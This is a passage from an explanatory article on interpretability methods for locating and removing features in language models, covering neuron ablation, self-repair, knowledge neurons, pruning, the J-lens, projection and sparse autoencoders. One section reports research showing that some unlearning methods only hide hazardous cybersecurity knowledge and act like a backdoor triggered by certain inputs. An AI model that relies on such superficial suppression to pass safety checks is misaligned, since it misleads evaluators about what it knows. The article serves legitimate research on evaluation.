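A follow-up study of the smallest Pythia found that neurons that were good at detecting a language often had little effect on the model, which makes the small effect in the larger model less surprising. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed the model through training and looked for single neurons that could tell German from English. They found 229 with an F1 score above 0.85 at some point in training. To silence a neuron, they fixed it at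 its average activation on English text.

Silencing most of the 229 neurons had no noticeable effect on either language. One neuron in layer 3 was the exception, and silencing it in the fully trained model raised the loss on German by over 10 percent. Some of this increase was direct, because the neuron itself makes common German tokens more likely. The rest was indirect, because some later neurons respond to the beginnings of common German word sequences and help complete them only when the layer 3 neuron is active.

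This neuron could detect German before the rest of the network depended on it much. By the 13th saved version of the model, it identified German with an F1 score of 0.9. Silencing it raised the loss by only 0.4 percent in the 20th version, but by over 10 percent in the 100th. Its ability to detect German improved only slightly after the 20th version, so the effect of silencing it grew mostly because the rest of the network had come to depend on it more.

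Ablation can also make a neuron look more necessary than it is. The model learned to complete many German three-token sequences early in training, when silencing the German neuron hardly affected its performance on them. In the finished model, silencing the neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences, even though the model had become only slightly better at them. Quirke and colleagues chose these sequences because they depended on the neuron, so the size of the effect isn't typical. But the result shows that a network can come to depend on a neuron for a task it could once do without that neuron.

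*CRANE* (2026) responds to this problem by counting a set of neurons as language neurons only if disabling them harms one language more than the others, however strongly they respond to it. This is a better criterion for suppressing a language, because the French and German results show that a highly accurate detector may have almost no effect on the output.

### Copies and finer features

The larger Pythia may have depended less on its French neuron because other neurons carried the same feature, or because it had split "French" into several finer features. Later layers may also have compensated for silencing it.

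If several neurons carried the same feature, the model could lose any one of them with little damage. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model handle the word "an" before a vowel. The experimenters silenced nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, then removed the six one at a time. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever neuron they removed, including the one with the strongest individual effect. In another group, which copies text from earlier in the passage, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Features therefore differ in how much they depend on a single neuron.

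Larger models seem to have many neurons involved in each language. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by how selectively they respond to one or a few of 21 languages. The most selective 1 percent included 681 neurons for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. The totals depend on the cutoff, and a neuron's selective response doesn't show that the model needs it. Still, a model with hundreds of selective neurons for a language probably doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

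Results from silencing groups of neurons support the same conclusion. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), silencing the neurons specific to one language harmed the model's performance in that language less than silencing them together with neurons shared with other languages. The language-specific neurons were therefore only part of what the model used for that language.

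The finer-features explanation depends on the kind of splitting that Cammarata reported for car neurons in larger image networks. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of it, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting online.

Suppose a large model had 40 neurons for different kinds of French, each active on a different fortieth of the text. If silencing one raised the loss by 8 percent on its fortieth and not at all elsewhere, the average rise would be 0.2 percent, the same as for the larger Pythia. As with the bed unit in the image network, the average effect can be small even when the damage to a small category is serious.

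The researchers checked the activations of their context neurons token by token, partly to make sure that a "French" neuron wasn't just a French-noun neuron. This makes the extreme version of the splitting explanation less likely, but a general French neuron could coexist with finer ones that contribute more to the model's predictions. Measuring the loss on each token would help to distinguish the explanations, because silencing the neuron should raise the loss a lot on a few tokens if the feature has split, and a little on many tokens if other neurons are copies of it.

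*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) offers a little more evidence about size. It found that boosting language neurons disrupted smaller models more than larger ones, and suggests that smaller models may concentrate a language's identity in fewer neurons. Either copies or finer features in larger models could explain this pattern.

### Compensation by later layers

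The remaining explanation is that the French neuron matters in the larger model, but later layers compensate when it is silenced. To measure this, researchers compare two effects of silencing a component. The direct effect is the change in the output with everything after the component held fixed. The total effect also includes how later layers respond. If they compensate, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

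McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They resampled the output of one attention layer, then measured the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred answer. In some cases, a later attention layer began to contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so it hadn't learned to compensate from having units switched off during training.

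A whole attention layer is much larger than a neuron. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) silenced single attention heads on ordinary text. Heads are the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately. The rest of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

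They found two causes, neither of which requires a backup that switches on after damage. One is normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model uses it. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The other cause is a few neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

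Later work suggests that such opposition is a large part of the explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons strongly influenced the verdict. They gradually changed these neurons' activations from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and observed how later neurons and other directions responded.

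Most of the later directions changed almost in a straight line with the size of the intervention, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough. Of the 81 directions examined, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. This opposition was already present in the undamaged model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed something similar at the level of whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is silenced.

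The verdict experiment also shows that larger models don't always depend less on single neurons. Llama-3-8B has more parameters than the Pythia model whose French neuron hardly mattered, yet replacing one neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement cut Llama's preference for the correct verdict by 53 percent. This intervention is stronger than silencing, since it supplies evidence for the wrong answer.

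Compensation probably doesn't explain the difference between the two Pythia models by itself, because it seems to weaken with size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) silenced attention heads in Pythia models whose task was to pick the correct one of two names from earlier in a sentence. They compared the models at the same direct damage, a drop of 0.5 in the difference between the two names' logits. In the model with 410 million parameters, later layers offset the whole drop and slightly more. In the model with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output.

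If language neurons behaved like the attention heads, silencing the French neuron should have done more damage in the larger model, but it did less. This comparison is indirect because it concerns attention heads on a single task and doesn't include the 70-million-parameter model, but it still makes copies or finer features a more likely explanation than compensation by later layers. A direct test would be to silence the French neuron in both models while holding all later layers at their normal outputs. If the loss in the larger model still barely changed, later layers could not be compensating for a large direct effect. Experimenters would then need to hold only some of the later layers fixed to find out which of them, if any, use the neuron.

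## Removing a fact by switching off neurons

A single fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", is a much narrower target for removal than a whole language. If a model stores the fact in a few neurons that do nothing else, switching them off will delete it and leave other facts intact. If the fact depends on many neurons that also serve other facts, any attempt to delete it this way will either be incomplete or damage those other facts.

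### How attribution finds knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such neurons in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words and has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. They used 27,738 facts, each linking two things by one of 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth". Each relation had about nine wordings that left the answer blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is __".

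They gave each neuron a score for each prompt. Let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is a, and let a₀ be its normal activation. The score is

a₀ ∫₀¹ P′(αa₀) dα = P(a₀) − P(0)

The left side is the method, integrated gradients. It raises the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps (20 here), measures how sensitive the probability is at each step, and adds up the results. The right side follows from basic calculus and is the probability lost by setting this one neuron to zero. The score therefore misses neurons that can replace each other, as does any ablation of one neuron at a time.

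The researchers then kept only the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the same fact, which removed neurons that respond to a particular phrasing. They adjusted the cutoff for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average. The resulting average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact mostly reflects this choice, so it doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

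### What suppressing them did

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Suppressing a similar number of neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by 1.5 percent, so attribution finds neurons that affect the answer. Still, a 29 percent drop would reduce a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the right answer would often remain the most likely one.

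Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each relation, they set the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so doubling the perplexity halves that probability.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Increase for this relation | Increase for other relations |
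|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 107% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 37% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 128% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 141% | 10.1% |

Switching off these 20 neurons, out of almost 37,000, does quite selective damage. However, a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT gave the correct birthplace an average probability of less than 0.1 percent even before the neurons were switched off. BERT held little information about birthplaces or occupations to erase. It predicted citizenship better, and there the average probability of the correct answer only fell from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38.

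Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons for Dublin therefore probably have more to do with capitals than with Ireland. In line with this, they were activated most by texts stating that Dublin was Ireland's capital, and much less by texts that mentioned Dublin and Ireland without the word "capital". Suppressing these neurons to delete one capital from the model would probably weaken its recall of others.

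### The objection that the edits change wording

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using sentences in which BERT has to choose between words like "this" and "these" to match a noun. The search found one neuron for singular nouns and another for plural ones, and by several measures grammar was as localized as facts. Any evidence the search gives that a few neurons hold "knowledge" of Dublin therefore applies to plurals too.

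Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which English grammar allows before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", although it is more common before plurals. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

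Zeroing the neurons also overturned few of the model's grammatical choices, at most 5.2 percent. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues on larger models, in which editing knowledge neurons replaced the old answer with the intended new one in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases.

ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, makes a stronger edit by altering the weights of an MLP layer instead of switching off neurons. It changed the answer in over 96 percent of cases, but related answers did not always change with it. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. If the edits had changed a stored fact about Canada or teeth, the answers in each pair should have changed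 together.

The low success rates may only mean that the experimenters changed too few neurons. Dai and colleagues had already noted that facts whose neurons are more widely distributed would require changing more of them. This also partly answers the toothache example, since a model could reach "dentist" from "toothache" and "tooth pain" through partly different neurons. Editing one set of neurons would then remove only part of the model's knowledge. The edit would still have failed to delete the fact, but that wouldn't show that MLP neurons hold no knowledge.

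Scattered effects are also weaker evidence of multiple functions than they seem. A neuron that represents "a plural noun is likely here" should affect every word that tends to accompany plural nouns. It could do that and still have a single function, though not one that matches a standard grammatical category.

### Pruning neurons to remove a skill

We can also try to delete a whole skill. In machine unlearning, researchers try to remove an ability or some knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) did this by pruning, which means permanently deleting neurons. They mainly targeted the ability to write computer code.

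They ranked neurons by the ratio

score = (average |activation| on code) / (average |activation| on other text + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron gets a high score if it is much more active on code than elsewhere. They deleted the 2 percent of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating helps because other parts of a model may take over from the deleted ones. Most MLP neurons are usually close to zero anyway, so fixing them at zero should be a relatively harmless replacement.

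In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT model, deleting enough neurons to remove about 80 percent of its accuracy on code also removed 20 percent of its accuracy on general text. When the loss on general text was limited to 5 percent, deleting neurons removed about 35 percent of the accuracy on code. Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. Removing an image classifier's ability to recognize birds did less damage to its other abilities, and removing Python did more damage to ability in other programming languages, as you would expect from how much the removed and retained abilities have in common.

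A ratio of 80 to 20 doesn't rule out features that are spread across many units. If "code" were one feature pointing in a random direction, silencing the 32 percent or so of units with the largest shares of it would remove 80 percent of the feature. Unrelated features would lose about 32 percent each. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the measured ones, because accuracy isn't proportional to the strength of a feature, but they are not far apart. But writing code must involve many features. If each had its own random direction, the units important to one would be unimportant to most of the others, and no small set of units would be important to code in general. The selectivity of the pruning therefore suggests that features used for code are concentrated in some of the same neurons.

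Pochinkov and Schoots were surprised that pruning was less selective in Pythia than in OPT and two other language models. Pythia was the only one of the four trained without dropout, and they had expected dropout to create redundancy and make skills harder to separate. But redundancy may not make pruning harder. If dropout leads a network to learn several copies of a neuron for code, each copy is active on code and gets a high score, so pruning removes them all. Zeroing one neuron at a time to measure its effect could miss every copy. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so dropout may not be the cause.

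The kind of neuron also mattered in the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. Pruning MLP neurons produced a gap of at most 60 percentage points between the loss on code and the loss on general text, while pruning units inside attention heads produced a gap of at most 28. In a Pythia model of similar size, the largest gap was about 46 points for both kinds.

### Reading a neuron's output with the J-lens

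Pochinkov and Schoots chose neurons based on when they are active. We can instead choose neurons based on what they output. If we can translate neuron j's fixed output vector oⱼ into words, we know what the neuron makes the model more likely to produce.

The simplest translation, called the logit lens, multiplies the vector by W_U, the matrix the model uses at the end to turn the residual stream into a score for each token. This works best in the late layers. A vector from an earlier layer still has many layers to pass through, so multiplying it by W_U right away can produce nonsense.

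The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, adds an estimate of what those layers do. For layer l, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream would alter the stream at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over many texts to get a matrix Jₗ. The scores for a neuron's output vector are then

scores = W_U Jₗ oⱼ

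apart from a normalization step. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the neuron tends to promote when its activation is positive, either immediately or later in the text.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma, an open model from Google, with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, while the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, before the model turns to "legs". The article also reports that researchers replaced the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using that direction.

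The J-lens has some weaknesses. It can only describe a vector in terms of single tokens, its results are usually noisy in the first third of a model, and Jₗ is an average that may be wrong for a particular text. The lens can also miss information that the model uses but never puts into words, such as some of what it tracks about syntax.

The Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel shows why a neuron's output is worth reading. According to Shone and Dunlap, "John" doesn't appear in an existing automated description based on when the neuron activates. The neuron is in layer 28 and is gated, meaning that it multiplies two readings together. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. The tokens it promotes are therefore the ones with the lowest scores.

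Silencing this neuron would remove the same push towards "John" in both cases, so it couldn't make the model forget John the Ripper without also weakening its answer about the Gospel.

### How many neurons a fact depends on

Shone and Dunlap then switched off neurons to make a model get facts wrong, and report that it usually takes many. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), removing a fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more neurons.

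This doesn't contradict the four neurons per fact in BERT, because Dai and colleagues set that number in advance and measured how much probability was lost, while Shone and Dunlap kept switching off neurons until the answer was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which contains the "John" neuron, has about 460,000 MLP neurons, so 273 would still be less than 0.1 percent of them.

Shone and Dunlap call facts "distributed" because of these numbers, and "readable" because the neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One fact they tested was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling it, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The model seems to have lost the information specific to García Márquez but kept other clues, such as his region and profession. They suggest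 that some of language models' false statements may arise in this way, with a plausible answer replacing a missing fact.

The example also shows that removing a fact doesn't necessarily make a model answer "I don't know". An experimenter who checks only that the right answer is gone would count the confident wrong answer "Borges" as a success.

The evidence for "readable" has a weakness, though. If you choose neurons because they affect the answer "García Márquez", many of them will promote words connected with García Márquez, and the J-lens will show those words. To show that the neurons' relation to the fact isn't just a result of this selection, you would have to find neurons for the steps leading to the answer, such as "Colombia" or "novelist", and judges would have to be able to tell them apart from neurons chosen for a different fact. Shone and Dunlap report that facts are recalled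 through several interpretable paths, which is more than a list of neurons that promote the answer.

### Unlearning that hides the answer

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to check whether existing unlearning methods had removed hazardous knowledge. These methods train the model's weights instead of switching off chosen neurons. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, to test publicly available models that other researchers had already put through unlearning.

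They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元 reports that some of the models chose the right option only about 25 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that the models gave to the answers themselves, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Guessing would rank it first for only a quarter of those questions.

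Some of those rankings could come from clues in the wording of the answers, since a model may prefer a plausible option without knowing the fact. A low ranking in the other nine models also does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because unlearning may have disrupted those models enough to make them fail for another reason. Still, a score near 25 percent on the usual test does not establish that a model has forgotten something.

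Training would have this effect because it rewards a model for no longer giving certain answers, and blocking an answer late in the computation can be a much smaller change than finding and deleting everything that supports it. Shone and Dunlap describe methods that generalize well as working similarly to a backdoor, in that a certain kind of input triggers the change in behavior.

Pruning, by contrast, deletes the weights of the chosen neurons, so their contribution is gone. The remaining neurons may still carry enough of the same information. Pochinkov and Schoots measured how well the pruned models predicted code, but a model could predict code badly for the same reason that an unlearned model picks the wrong letter.

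### Superposition, redundancy or a shared output

Having to silence many neurons to remove a fact is not in itself a sign of superposition. Suppose the right answer leads the next most likely one by 5 in logits, and 100 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead. One might represent "Colombian", another "novelist" and another "magic realism", and none of them needs a second function. You would still have to silence 50 of them to close the gap. Several copies of the same neuron would give the same result if their contributions added up, and so would one feature spread over 100 polysemantic neurons.

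Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by how many features a given kind of readout can recover per dimension. Counting the neurons behind one fact doesn't measure this ratio.

The count is some evidence of how widely a fact is spread. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. If a fact were a feature with a random direction in that layer, the 273 neurons with the largest shares would hold about 14 percent of it, and the top 44 about 3 percent. Removing half of it would take almost 1,800 neurons. A 3 percent loss could change an answer that was only just ahead, but this is unlikely to explain most of the facts. The neurons in the experiment could also be in different layers, in which case an even spread would put a still smaller share of the fact on each one. Facts are therefore probably much more concentrated than random directions would be. They could still be in superposition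 on a smaller scale, as in the toy network where each feature activated five to seven shared neurons.

Dai and colleagues found that in BERT, facts with the same relation shared more than ten times as many neurons on average as facts with different relations, which suggests that some neurons represent the relation. Two facts with different relations still shared an average of 0.09 neurons, compared with about 0.006 if four neurons per fact had been picked at random from a single layer. Superposition could explain the difference, but so could facts having the same answer, since a city can be a birthplace, a workplace and a capital.

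The "John" neuron is a clear case of a shared output because it contributes to recalling two unrelated facts through a single output direction. Shone and Dunlap found few neurons in their sample that add two unrelated concepts at once. Related functions and shared words therefore explain most of what they saw in individual neurons during fact recall.

Llama-3.1-8B's 460,000 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, the stream could still hold many features in superposition, and silencing neurons one by one would not reveal this.

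Experimenters could distinguish the explanations by silencing the neurons for a single fact and then testing thousands of others. If the neurons have shared outputs or related functions, the damaged facts should resemble the target. They might have the same answer, or concern other Latin American novelists. If unrelated features share the neurons because they seldom occur together, silencing them should also damage facts unrelated to the target. The facts compared would need to be ones the model was about equally confident in beforehand, because silencing almost any neurons can change an answer that the model only slightly preferred.

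## Suppressing a direction instead of a unit

Silencing units one at a time is a poor way to remove a feature that is spread over many of them. If we know the feature's direction, we can subtract the activation vector's component along it and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged.

### What projection removes

The standard method is projection. We take the dot product of h with the feature direction wᵢ, which has length 1, and subtract that much of the direction:

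h′ = h − (h · wᵢ)wᵢ

The new vector has no component along wᵢ, since h′ · wᵢ = h · wᵢ − h · wᵢ = 0. To find the effect on each feature, we write h as Σ fⱼwⱼ. The contribution of feature j then changes from fⱼwⱼ to

fⱼ(wⱼ − cos θᵢⱼ wᵢ)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two directions and cos θᵢⱼ is their dot product. For feature i itself the angle is zero, so nothing remains. For any other feature, reading what remains along wⱼ gives fⱼ(1 − cos²θᵢⱼ). Projection therefore removes feature i completely, and also removes the fraction cos²θᵢⱼ of every feature that overlaps with it. Zeroing a unit is the special case in which wᵢ is the unit's own axis, and cos²θᵢⱼ is then the unit's share of feature j.

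In the earlier example of French and dogs, the two directions were perpendicular but lay at 45 degrees to the units. Zeroing the first unit changed the readings from 3 for French and 1 for dogs to 2 for both. Projecting out the French direction instead gives the activations (−0.71, 0.71), which read as 0 for French and still 1 for dogs.

Suppressing a direction doesn't help the pentagon in the same way. Projecting out feature 1 damages the other four features as much as silencing unit 1 did when feature 1 lay along it, however the pentagon is turned. Two of the four still lose 65.5 percent of their signal. Choosing the right direction works even when features don't line up with units, but it can't remove a feature without damaging others that overlap with it.

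Overlap matters much less in a wide layer. With random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions, projection removes all of the target but only 0.1 percent of each other feature on average, the same as silencing a single unit would. Silencing enough units to halve the target would remove about 12 percent of each other feature. Random directions are a favorable case, though. If the directions for French and Spanish were 45 degrees apart, removing all of one would remove half of the other.

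### Subtracting only what the feature contributed

Projection damages other features because h · wᵢ contains both fᵢ, the value of feature i, and interference from every overlapping feature, and projection subtracts both. If we knew fᵢ for a given input, we could subtract only fᵢwᵢ, leaving exactly the sum of the other features' contributions. The other features would keep their whole signal and lose only the interference from feature i.

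In practice we have to estimate fᵢ. If the estimate is too low by e, then e times the feature direction stays in the vector and adds e cos θᵢⱼ to the reading of feature j. Projection avoids this error because it removes the feature whatever its value.

Suppose only feature 3 of the pentagon is present, at strength 1, and we want to remove feature 1. The reading along feature 1 is −0.81, so projection changes the vector even though feature 1 is absent, and feature 3's reading falls from 1 to 0.35. If we first pass the reading through a ReLU, the estimate for feature 1 is zero and we correctly leave the vector alone. But when features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is only 0.19, and subtracting that amount leaves 81 percent of feature 1 in place. A good estimate has to account for the other features present.

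### How a sparse autoencoder supplies directions and amounts

The feature directions of a trained network are unknown, but a sparse autoencoder can learn a set of candidates from the activations, along with a way of estimating how much of each is present. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

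The autoencoder approximates the layer's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where b is a constant vector and each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1. It estimates the amounts by

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

where Wₑ is a learned matrix with one row for each direction, and bₑ is a list of learned biases. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the amounts, so that only a few are above zero on any input. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and varied the number of directions from 512 to 131,072. They mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 directions, eight for each neuron.

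The rows of Wₑ can differ from the directions dᵢ, so training can adjust a row to discount features that often interfere. A negative bias also turns small false readings into zero. The autoencoder can therefore estimate a feature's value better than a simple dot product can. To suppress the feature, we subtract fᵢ(x)dᵢ from x.

The autoencoder was chosen partly because it is a weak method. A more powerful search could recover features that the network itself cannot read. The autoencoder estimates features with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, roughly what an MLP layer does, so later layers could plausibly read the same features.

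Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks whose neurons each respond to a single feature, which would make suppressing directions unnecessary. In some cases they let only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token with certainty when the neuron is on and guesses among the other three when it is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features. No direction can separate those features afterwards, because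 both produce the same activation.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared units and features by trying to remove an unwanted cue. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

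The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. People looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. The researchers set those 55 features to zero. They had planned to do the same with units, but people could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they gave the units an advantage by picking the 55 with the greatest effect on gender in the balanced data. For comparison, they also picked 55 features this way.

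| Components removed | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units, picked using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features, picked using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features, picked by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |

A classifier that ignored gender would agree with it 50 percent of the time, so removing features almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, while removing units left much of it. After the features picked by people were removed, further training on the original biased data raised accuracy on profession to 93.1 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for a classifier trained on balanced data.

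Marks and colleagues replaced units with their average values and features with zero. This difference probably mattered little, because most features are already zero on most inputs. Their definition of a unit matters more. They called any coordinate of a hidden vector a "neuron", and their autoencoders covered the residual stream and the outputs that attention and MLP layers add to it. These coordinates are not the hidden neurons inside an MLP layer, and in theory the spaces they belong to have no privileged basis.

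Each of these vectors has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M. If gender were a random direction in that 512-dimensional space, the 55 coordinates with the largest shares would hold about 46 percent of its squared length. The partial success of removing units is therefore roughly what we'd expect if features aren't aligned with single units, whether or not they also overlap.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the test with autoencoders specialized for rare concepts and varied the number of removed units from 1 to 200. Removing units still worked less well than removing features, so the limit of 55 doesn't explain the result. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) extended the method to Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times larger. Removing up to 50 features from one layer also improved a biased classifier there, and with newer types of autoencoder, removing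 a single feature was enough.

Marks and colleagues found an even larger gap for grammar. They measured how many components Pythia-70M needs to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". With all other components fixed at their averages, fewer than 100 features preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half of it took around 1,500 units. Removing a few features destroyed the ability, but hundreds of units had to be removed for the same effect. The first comparison overstates the features' advantage, because the part of each vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct counted as a single component, although it has many dimensions. The removal result doesn't depend on this, since it held even when the researchers left all of the unreconstructed parts in place.

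### Units and features in the 2025 benchmark

Units did better in a larger comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which tests methods for locating a chosen piece of information inside a language model. Marks did not contribute to it, but Mueller had also worked on the classifier study.

The benchmark swaps the information instead of deleting it. For example, if a method has found the features for a city's continent, giving them the values they have for Tokyo should change the model's completion of "Paris is on the continent of" to "Asia". The same swap should not change the answer when the prompt asks which country Paris is in. A method scores well only if it replaces enough of the target information and leaves everything else unchanged.

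The researchers compared five ways of choosing what to swap. The crudest was to swap the whole vector. Three others trained a mask to select individual units, features of publicly available sparse autoencoders, or principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The fifth, distributed alignment search, learns new perpendicular directions from examples of the target information. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. They leave out principal components, which generally did no better than units.

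| Target | Whole vector | Units | Autoencoder features | Directions learned for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 53% | 68% | 64% | 75% |
| A city's country | 47% | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| A city's language | 47% | 58% | 55% | 63% |
| Position of the answer, questions about colors | 46% | 66% | 58% | 77% |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 47% | 69% | 55% | 74% |

Directions learned for the target did best, which is evidence that information in these vectors doesn't line up with units. But the autoencoder features did worse than the units on every row. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the features nearly tied the units on continents, at 64 percent to 66, and were one point ahead in the best layer. On answer positions in the color questions, the features reached only 65 percent even in their best Gemma layer, compared with 84 percent for units and 77 percent for swapping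 the whole vector.

The autoencoders were at a disadvantage against alignment search because they were trained without the targets to produce one dictionary for all purposes, while alignment search trained its directions to pass this test. The comparison with units is fairer, since the same method selected from both using the same examples. It suggests that good directions exist but these autoencoders often didn't learn them.

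Units may have done better here than in the profession classifier because the mask had no fixed limit like the 55 in that experiment. A mask with enough coordinates can capture most of a direction, even one spread over all of them. Such a mask could also swap a lot of unrelated information, but the benchmark checks only a few other attributes, so a swap that preserves a city's country and language might still damage hundreds of features that nobody tested.

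In all five rows, the "units" were again coordinates of the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (November 2026) argued that well-trained transformers compress many features into the stream, where space is scarce, but not into the hidden neurons of MLP layers. This is partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If this is right, we can infer little about MLP neurons from the failures of unit suppression in the stream. It would also be less surprising that, as Arora and colleagues found, a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

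### Unlearning with autoencoder features

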